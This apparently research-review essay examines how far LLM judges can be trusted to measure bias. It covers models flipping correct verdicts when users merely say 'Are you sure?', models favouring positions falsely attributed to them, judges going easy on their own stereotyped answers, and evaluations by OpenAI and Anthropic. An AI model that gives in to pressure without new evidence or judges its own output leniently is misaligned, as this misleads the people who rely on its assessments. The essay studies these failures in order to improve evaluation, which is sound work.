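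Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists and obtained usable verdicts for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The match was partly a coincidence, because Haiku's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the figure. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied, so a high or low value reflected the test set rather than the quality of the judge.

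Haiku's errors were also almost all in one direction. It marked 10.4% of the missing items as present but only 0.1% of the present items as missing. A bias judge with the same tendency would flag many harmless texts but miss few stereotypes. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient for the correct verdicts as well as the judge's, and reporting both types of error separately.

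## Does a model change its verdict when it is challenged or shown its earlier answer?

Language models often change a verdict when someone challenges it, but they tend to keep it when the input shows that they gave it. Unlike asking the same question in a new conversation, a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" keeps the first verdict in the input and also questions it. Either the earlier verdict or the challenge can affect the reply.

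Researchers have mostly studied these effects with factual questions and moral dilemmas. The main exception is some work on self-correction, which measures social bias. The other results show which way a challenge or an earlier answer pushes a model, but a model judging bias could change its verdict at quite different rates.

### Hiding or showing the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of seeing an earlier answer from the effect of advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In the second turn, they either left its first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They also told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% (chance) to 100%. They invented this adviser,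 so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

Overall, Gemma changed 32.5% of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but did change some hidden ones, which shows how much random sampling and small changes to the prompt can change answers by themselves. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if its answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

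Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should therefore lose some confidence but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. A shift that large would lower the confidence in this example to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence about 1.1 times the correct amount, so the overreaction was specific to disagreement.

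Gemma switched its answer more than half the time when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed with it, if its first answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 77%. On a question with two options, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, so the advice provided no information.

Gemma was not just copying visible answers, because whether it kept one depended on which answer was shown and which model was credited with it. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display was accurate. When the prompt credited the first answer to a different model, Gemma no longer favored visible answers, changing 33.2% of them and 31.3% of hidden ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers.

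If a model judging bias behaves in the same way, it will look more stable than it is when asked to confirm a label it can see, and less stable than it is when asked to respond to an objection.

### "Are you sure?"

An earlier experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models change their answers when a challenge contains no new information. It ran 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. None of the tasks was about social bias. On average, the models flipped 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the models always chose the top-scoring token.

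All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Accuracy still fell because they started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4, for example, started with 88.4% of its answers correct. It changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, and 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise it by at most 3.5 points. Overall, its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

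The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" flipped 27% of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" flipped 57%. Adding a claim to have a PhD in linguistics flipped 47%, so plain disagreement was at least as effective as claiming expertise.

Flips can also go mostly in one direction. When GPT-4 judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources, about 95% of its flips were from "inconsistent" to "consistent". An evaluator who challenged a bias judge on every text might see a similar shift and wrongly attribute it to the texts.

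These models date from 2023, and some newer ones hold their positions better. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale. In one study, they reminded each model of its earlier answer and argued for a different one. When the new answer was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way to it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. A judge that rates stereotyping on a scale might therefore yield more to a mild correction than to a demand for the opposite rating.

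Moral dilemmas are closer to bias judgments than latitudes are, because people can often defend more than one answer to either.

### Whose answer is it?

Wang and Koch also took a position each model did not prefer, falsely told the model that this had been its previous answer, and measured how often it then favoured that position over its real preference. GPT-4o did so 90% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for GPT-5.4.

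How often a model adopted a position depended on who the prompt said it came from. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The differences were smaller in newer models, but all eight adopted a position more often when the prompt attributed it to them than when it attributed it to another AI. Models that had adopted the false position sometimes kept it even after being given an argument for their original answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 27% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%.

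A model can also treat a text as its own because of where it appears in the conversation. Chat software marks each passage as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and placed a candidate answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it was in their own turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence. The researchers tested every option this way, including ones a model would not have chosen, so the effect doesn't require the model to have produced the answer.

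The size of re-judge inconsistency could therefore depend on whether the sentence is in the user's turn or the model's. The model may judge a finished sentence about nurses and surgeons more harshly when it is in the user's turn, but no one seems to have tested this with stereotypes.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

Psychologists use cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, to explain why people stand by what they have said. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes, and may change the attitude to remove the conflict. Someone who agrees to write an essay against their own view often moves towards the essay's position. The shift is weaker or absent if they were ordered to write it, because they can attribute the essay to the order.

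Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Their second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The average ratings, in standard deviations, were as follows.

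| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The ratings followed the essays whether or not GPT-4o was offered a choice. Compared with the control essays, the favourable essay raised ratings by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one, and the hostile essay lowered them by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. Dissonance theory predicts that choice will enlarge the shift. Dependence on context could explain why the ratings followed the essays, since a page of praise makes further praise more likely, but it gives no particular reason for the choice to matter. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, though not that it is conscious.

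About three quarters of the shift, however, occurred without any choice, which is unusual in people. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) showed that GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay even when the essay was supplied in the user's message instead of written by the model. This is strong evidence that context can produce the basic shift, but they repeated only the first study, which did not vary choice. They attribute the choice effect to language models being generally sensitive to wording, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and his co-authors answer that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

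A model might also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the result it has read about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises this possibility for psychological tests of language models generally. It is a serious alternative explanation here because social psychology textbooks routinely cover essay-writing studies of dissonance.

Researchers could combine the two designs by offering GPT-4o a choice of essay, then either letting it write the essay or supplying one. If the choice mattered only when GPT-4o wrote the essay, the result would look more like dissonance. If it mattered equally in both cases, the wording of the offer would be the better explanation. Even the first result would not identify a single theory of attitude change. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) found that simulated people could show attitude change whether they followed rules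 from dissonance theory or from either of two rival theories.

Neither dissonance nor dependence on context can explain re-judge inconsistency, so the dispute between them matters less here. Both predict that a model will judge a stereotype more favourably just after writing it, but in re-judge inconsistency the model judges it less favourably.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge may also favour its own work when it isn't told who the author is. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this self-preference, and distinguishes it from self-recognition, the ability to tell its own text from text by humans or other models. A judge could show self-preference without self-recognition, for instance if it favoured a style that it also writes in.

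A model that prefers its own text may be right, because the text may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, but the harmful kind persisted, particularly on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models gave bad answers less often, but favoured them more when they did. Having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

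If self-preference extends to stereotypes, a model should be lenient towards a biased sentence it wrote. ChatGPT did the opposite in 2023, when it rejected every stereotyped statement it had written. The two findings are compatible, because in the 2023 test the model only filled in the names of two groups in a fixed template, which left hardly any style of its own to prefer. It also judged each statement separately, while self-preference usually involves comparing texts. A model could call two stories biased and still pick its own as the less biased one.

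The results on harmful self-preference suggest that a model which doesn't recognise a stereotype may write it and then approve it. The model would count as consistent in a re-judge test, although this is a worse failure than writing a stereotype and then rejecting it.

### When a second look reduces bias

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether having a model revise its answers reduces social bias. They used 2,118 questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA in which the context doesn't identify the right person, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model answered each question and gave its reasoning. A critic then gave the answer one point each for being coherent, considering all the relevant information, and avoiding stereotypes and other assumptions. The model revised any answer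 that scored less than three, up to three times.

The critic was either the same model in the same conversation or a copy of it without access to that conversation. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column is for a single attempt without reasoning, with an instruction in the prompt not to rely on stereotypes.

| Model | First answer | After criticism in the same conversation | After criticism by a separate copy | One attempt with a warning |
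|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4% | 52.7% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.9% | 90.1% | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 82.4% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 89.4% |

Reviewing the answers helped all three models, and having a separate copy of the model review them helped more. In the same conversation, GPT-3.5 objected to 18% of wrong answers, while a separate copy objected to 41%. The figures were 55% and 80% for LLaMA-3, and 79% and 85% for GPT-4o-mini.

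One question was whether a Hindu or a Mormon visitor to a farm was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu visitor. As a critic in the same conversation, it scored this answer three out of three and found no stereotype in it. A separate copy of the model scored the answer zero and criticized the stereotype.

This is the most direct evidence that models can be lenient towards their own biased answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues compare self-correction to slow, deliberate thinking in people, but deliberation alone can't explain why the separate copy did better, because both kinds of critic followed the same procedure. The critic in the shared conversation probably did worse because that conversation contained the model's answer and its argument for it.

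The choice of critic mattered even more for GPT-3.5. With LLaMA-3 as the critic, its accuracy rose to 92.6%. But when GPT-3.5 criticised GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was only 80.6%, slightly below the 83.3% it achieved by answering once with no reasoning and no warning.

Judging by the last column of the table, some of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what is wanted. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, a warning at the start worked better than criticism in the same conversation. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that instructions such as "please do not be biased" may make a moral answer more likely without making the model's internal states more moral.

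Neutral requests to improve an answer also seem to affect models differently from expressions of doubt. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, found that repeated rounds of such requests, including on moral tasks, led models to a stable answer. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that self-correction works best at a temperature of zero and with prompts that don't suggest the answer is right or wrong, unlike "I don't think so, are you sure?"

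In the bias experiment, "unknown" was the correct answer to every question, so a critic that pushed every answer towards "unknown" would have looked perfect. Adding questions whose context identifies the person would show whether the second look makes models fairer or only more reluctant to answer.

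## How far can LLM judges be trusted to measure bias?

Developers use LLM judges to measure bias in their own models, so a fault in a judge can distort what the public learns about those models. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several such evaluations in some detail. Their checks show that LLM judges usually agree with each other, but provide much less evidence that judges agree with people, particularly about race.

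### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked their judges

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a test of whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. Researchers generated two responses to the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between the responses reflected a harmful stereotype, without being told which response went with which name.

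OpenAI checked GPT-4o as a judge by having it and human raters assess the same public chats. They agreed more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes and less often about racial and ethnic ones. GPT-4o then assessed private chats by itself, so that OpenAI's researchers didn't have to read them. It found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases for older models in some subject areas.

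GPT-4o also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may have produced fewer, or GPT-4o may have missed more, which is hard to rule out because it agreed with people less often about race. Even its 90% agreement with people about gender is hard to interpret unless we know how common stereotypes were in the public chats. If they were rare, a judge that always answered "no stereotype" would also agree with people most of the time.

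Both companies later evaluated political bias, which differs from stereotyping but raises the same questions about the judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions that researchers wrote on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored the answers from 0 to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

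OpenAI checked the scores against reference answers written to illustrate its own standards. This check can show whether the judge applies those standards, but not whether liberals and conservatives would agree with the scores. The post doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people. Even the reference answers didn't get a perfect 0 under the strict scoring rules. The judge, GPT-5 in reasoning mode, was also one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers and may have favored them.

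Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for help with the same topic from opposing political sides. Sonnet checked whether the two answers were similarly helpful (even-handedness), whether each acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether each refused the request. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, itself on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

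Anthropic then had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 judge a subsample of 250 prompts. The correlations below are between each judge's overall scores for the tested models and Sonnet's.

| What the judge assessed | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On all three measures, Sonnet's scores were closer to Opus 4.1's than to GPT-5's, perhaps because the two Claude models share a developer. With only six models, though, one unusual model such as Llama 4 can greatly affect a correlation.

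On individual pairs, Sonnet's verdicts about even-handedness matched Opus 4.1's 94% of the time and GPT-5's 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the test, warns that these rates are hard to interpret because most pairs were even-handed. It also gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

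Kappa was 0.76 for Sonnet and Opus, and 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5. If the 0.55 and the 92% agreement describe the same verdicts, chance agreement was about 82%, so the 92% is a more modest result than it looks. Two judges that each called a random 90% of the pairs even-handed would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Anthropic compares these rates with the 85% agreement it observed among human graders in a similar task. That figure doesn't show how often the human graders would have agreed with Sonnet. Models may be more consistent than people because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they learned similar standards from similar text.

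The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. When Anthropic's researchers read those answers, they found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got a more persuasive case. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Sonnet gave more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and quality. The judges seem to have used different definitions of even-handedness, so neither was necessarily wrong. But the choice of judge mattered more for Llama 4 than for the other models, which can distort a comparison between them.

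Anthropic has continued to use the test, reporting scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The one-point difference is too small to rank the two models, given that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs they both judged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for QA. The Bias Benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge because every question has a fixed correct answer, but for the same reason it can't measure bias in a story or an essay.

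### Errors that judges share

Agreement among three judges is stronger evidence than one judge's verdict only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, the vote will still be right only 80% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors are correlated when an evaluator samples the same judge several times. On a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. To predict how often a jury would be right, they let the chance of a correct verdict, q, vary from item to item:

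q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

where p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, a majority of three votes is right about 80.5% of the time, so the two extra votes add half a percentage point. This correction worked well in practice. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and the corrected predictions missed it by 0.8.

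Yang and colleagues found that combining different models in a jury also helped less than it would have if the judges' errors were independent. They tested general answer quality rather than bias, but judges trained on similar text and similar human preferences could easily share mistakes about stereotypes too.

Judges may also have the same idea of good behaviour as the models they assess. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. A panel of three LLM judges rated all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of them. No judge rated a model from its own developer.

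People and LLM judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five traits. The models' self-descriptions hardly predicted the human ratings (0.09). For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings.

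If a single trait explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with self-descriptions and 0.59 with human ratings, so the minimum would be about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, so the judges' scores and the self-descriptions may share something that the human ratings lack. Differences in answer length and formatting didn't explain this.

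The evidence is still weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.04, not adjusted for the number of traits tested. With 25 models, the shortfall from 0.31 could be due to chance. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, not established. The other four traits didn't show it clearly, and none of the five was about social bias.

In research on re-judge inconsistency, a researcher might ask a model whether it endorses stereotypes, have an LLM judge assess its stories, and take agreement between the two as evidence that the model's statements are accurate. If the model and the judge have both learned that a well-behaved assistant sounds balanced and considerate, they could agree even when people would find the stories stereotyped, and adding more LLM judges wouldn't reveal the problem.

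### When the judge adds a stereotype

A judge can recognise that a text is biased and still rely on stereotypes when reasoning about it. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, call this second-order bias. They gave models 2,457 biased texts about various social groups. For each text, the model had to describe the demographics of a person who would find it acceptable, or answer "Unknown". A separate task asked who would not find it acceptable. The prompts contained no information about any such person, so the researchers counted only "Unknown" as unbiased.

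They measured second-order bias as the average number of demographic details per answer:

SOB = α × μ

Here α is the share of answers that gave any details, and μ is the average number of details in those answers. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first and had to say who would accept a text, it gave details 83% of the time and scored 5.33, so its answers with details averaged about 6.4 details each (5.33 ÷ 0.83). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave details slightly more often, 86% of the time, but scored only 1.42. Two versions of Qwen 3.5 almost always answered "Unknown" to this question, though the reasoning version usually guessed when asked who would reject a text.

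Some of these guesses are more reasonable than the scores suggest. Models often named men as the people who would accept a text against women, and men may well accept such texts more often. Mothilal and colleagues reply, correctly, that a group pattern doesn't reveal who a particular individual is, but a model asked to describe a person may be giving a likely example rather than identifying a particular individual. Scores fell substantially for the GPT models when the prompt gave more prominence to "Unknown" as a valid answer, though most models still guessed.

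Other answers are harder to defend. In 44% of the answers about anti-Muslim texts, models named Muslims among the people who would accept them, compared with 16% for non-Muslims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with minimal reasoning did this for 53% of the anti-Muslim texts. A simple association with the word "Muslim" in the text probably explains that, since a statistical tendency can't plausibly do so.

The task doesn't measure whether a judge correctly labels a text as biased, so a model with a high score could still be an accurate judge in an ordinary audit. But the models' responses varied with the group a text was about. GPT-5.1 with minimal reasoning gave an average of 3.2 details about who would accept a text against women, compared with 4.6 for a text against Mexicans. If a judge's mistakes also vary with the group, an audit could be wrong about which groups a model treats worst.

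### Correcting the number of flagged outputs

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate bias when most of the outputs are unbiased. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 50 are biased. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94% correctly flags 45 of the 50 biased texts and wrongly flags 57 of the 950 unbiased ones. It flags 102 texts in total, about twice the true number, and more than half of the flags are mistakes. Its accuracy is 93.8%, slightly below the 95% that a judge would get by calling every text unbiased.

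An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Let π be the true share of biased texts, q the share that the judge flags, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from biased texts that the judge catches and unbiased ones that it mistakes for biased:

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.102 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.84 = 0.05, the correct share. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which 57 of the flags are wrong.

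The formula also shows why re-judge inconsistency doesn't by itself make a model a bad judge. A model that writes stereotypes and then flags them has the sensitivity a judge needs. In the 2023 test by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT rejected all 909 of its stereotyped statements, a sensitivity of 100% if every one of them was biased. But the test included no acceptable statements, so it couldn't measure ChatGPT's specificity. A judge that rejects everything also has a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity is 0%, which makes the formula's denominator zero and correction impossible.

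Applying one pair of error rates to everything can produce false differences. In each row below, 50 of the 1,000 texts are biased, but the judge's error rates vary. The last column shows the formula's result if the evaluator assumes 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity in every row.

| Texts judged | Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Texts flagged | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 94% | 102 | 5.0% |
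| Model B, whose cautious style causes fewer false alarms | 90% | 98% | 64 | 0.5% |
| Texts about a group whose stereotypes the judge often misses | 60% | 94% | 87 | 3.2% |

Model B looks one-tenth as biased as Model A, although the two are equally biased. If the judge's real specificity for Model B were 99%, the formula would give a negative share of biased answers. The evaluator would need separate error rates for each model, and for each social group within that model's answers.

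Error rates can also change with the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge saw labelled examples and then accepted or rejected items from two video question-answering datasets. When three quarters of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the items in one dataset and 83% in the other, which was 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. When three quarters were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. An evaluator who adds examples to a prompt therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

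False alarms become a bigger problem as bias becomes rarer. If only one text in 1,000 were biased, the judge in the example would flag about 61, at most one of them correctly. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. If that is the share the judge flagged, then false alarms also made up less than 0.01% of responses, because the flagged share includes them. But the judge may still have missed many biased responses. The true share can be no higher than q / Se, which is 0.02% if the judge catches half of the biased responses and 0.1% if it catches a tenth.

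### A procedure for testing a judge

No single check covers all these problems. The table lists eight steps an evaluator could take before relying on a judge, along with one fault each step can reveal and one it can't.

| Step | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately whether a statement is true, typical and fair | A judge that calls accurate statements about groups biased | A mistaken belief about what is true or typical |
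| Include reversed and harmless statements | A judge that objects to any mention of a group, or protects only some groups | Mistakes about more subtle bias in longer texts |
| Hide who wrote the text | Verdicts that depend on the stated author | A preference for a familiar style |
| Swap the order of answers and labels | A preference for a position | A preference that doesn't depend on position |
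| Repeat the runs | Random changes of verdict | A mistake that the judge makes every time |
| Use judges from different developers | Mistakes specific to one judge | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Compare the verdicts with those of varied human raters | Mistakes shared by LLM judges | Prejudices or blind spots that the raters share |
| Report uncertainty | Differences too small to rely on | A poor definition of bias |

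As with the sentence about nurses and surgeons, the right verdict can depend on which of the three questions in the first step the judge is answering, and a single label doesn't show which one that was. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for example, prompts its judge to decide only whether a narrative favours one option, favours the other or stays neutral. A narrative that favours an option because of good evidence would get the same label as one that favours it because of a stereotype, and the evaluator couldn't tell which it was without already knowing that the evidence favoured neither option.

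For the second step, the evaluator could swap the groups in each text and have the judge assess both versions. "Men make better nurses because they are naturally caring" has the same fault as the version about women, so a judge that flags only one is applying a double standard.

Direct evidence supports hiding an answer's author from the judge. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions and, without changing the answers themselves, added a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:", or a note that the author belonged to an admired or disliked group. Many labels made no difference, but across seven judges and several kinds of irrelevant cue, negative cues tended to lower scores more than positive ones raised them. In three open models, Xu and colleagues reproduced the biased scores by changing the models' activations, and reversed them by making the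 opposite change.

Hiding the author removes information the judge needs when a text's meaning depends on who wrote it. A word that members of a group use for themselves may be an insult when someone else uses it. The evaluator should judge such cases separately, with the context a human rater would have.

It makes sense to test stability before paying for human labels. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose doing this in two stages. They first give the judge several versions of its prompt with small changes, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. A statistical model then separates the quality of each text from the effect of each prompt:

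P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of the text, β is how high that quality must be to reach a score of k under a given prompt, and α is how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. Only judges that give sufficiently consistent measurements go on to the second stage, a comparison with people. For a bias judge, θ would be how biased a text is. A judge that fails the first stage needs a better prompt or a replacement, and comparing it with people would waste the raters' time.

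When judges from different developers disagree, the evaluator should read some of the texts instead of just taking a vote. Anthropic did this and found that GPT-5 and Sonnet differed over polite answers that avoided the request. A vote would have produced a verdict on each pair without revealing that the instructions were ambiguous.

Human raters need checking too. In Contreras's study, people agreed only modestly about individual answers, with reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.43, although each model's average typically combined 37 ratings. One rater per text is therefore too few for a reliable comparison. In a study of bias, the raters should include members of the groups the texts describe, and the evaluator should report those members' verdicts separately as well as the combined result. If most of the disabled raters call a text demeaning and most of the others don't, a simple majority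 vote would hide that disagreement, which is the most useful result.

The raters should also see texts that the judge didn't flag. In the example with 1,000 texts, they could check all 102 flagged texts and a random 300 of the other 898. The share of biased texts is then

π = q × (share of flagged texts that are biased) + (1 − q) × (share of unflagged texts that are biased)

which gives 0.102 × 45/102 + 0.898 × 5/898 = 0.05 if the raters' samples match the whole set. This method doesn't borrow error rates from another model, so it avoids the false difference between Models A and B. The hard part is estimating how much the judge missed. Even if the raters found no bias in any of the 300 unflagged texts, up to about 1% of all the unflagged texts could still be biased, which would mean nine missed texts.

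Uncertainty in the judge's error rates can matter more than the number of texts it judges. Suppose the evaluator had estimated the 90% sensitivity from 50 biased texts and the 94% specificity from 200 unbiased ones. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected 5% would run from about 0.6% to 9.4%. Most of that width comes from the specificity, because a small error in it affects the estimate for the 95% of texts that are unbiased. Checking the judge on 2,000 unbiased texts instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about 2.4% to 7.6%.
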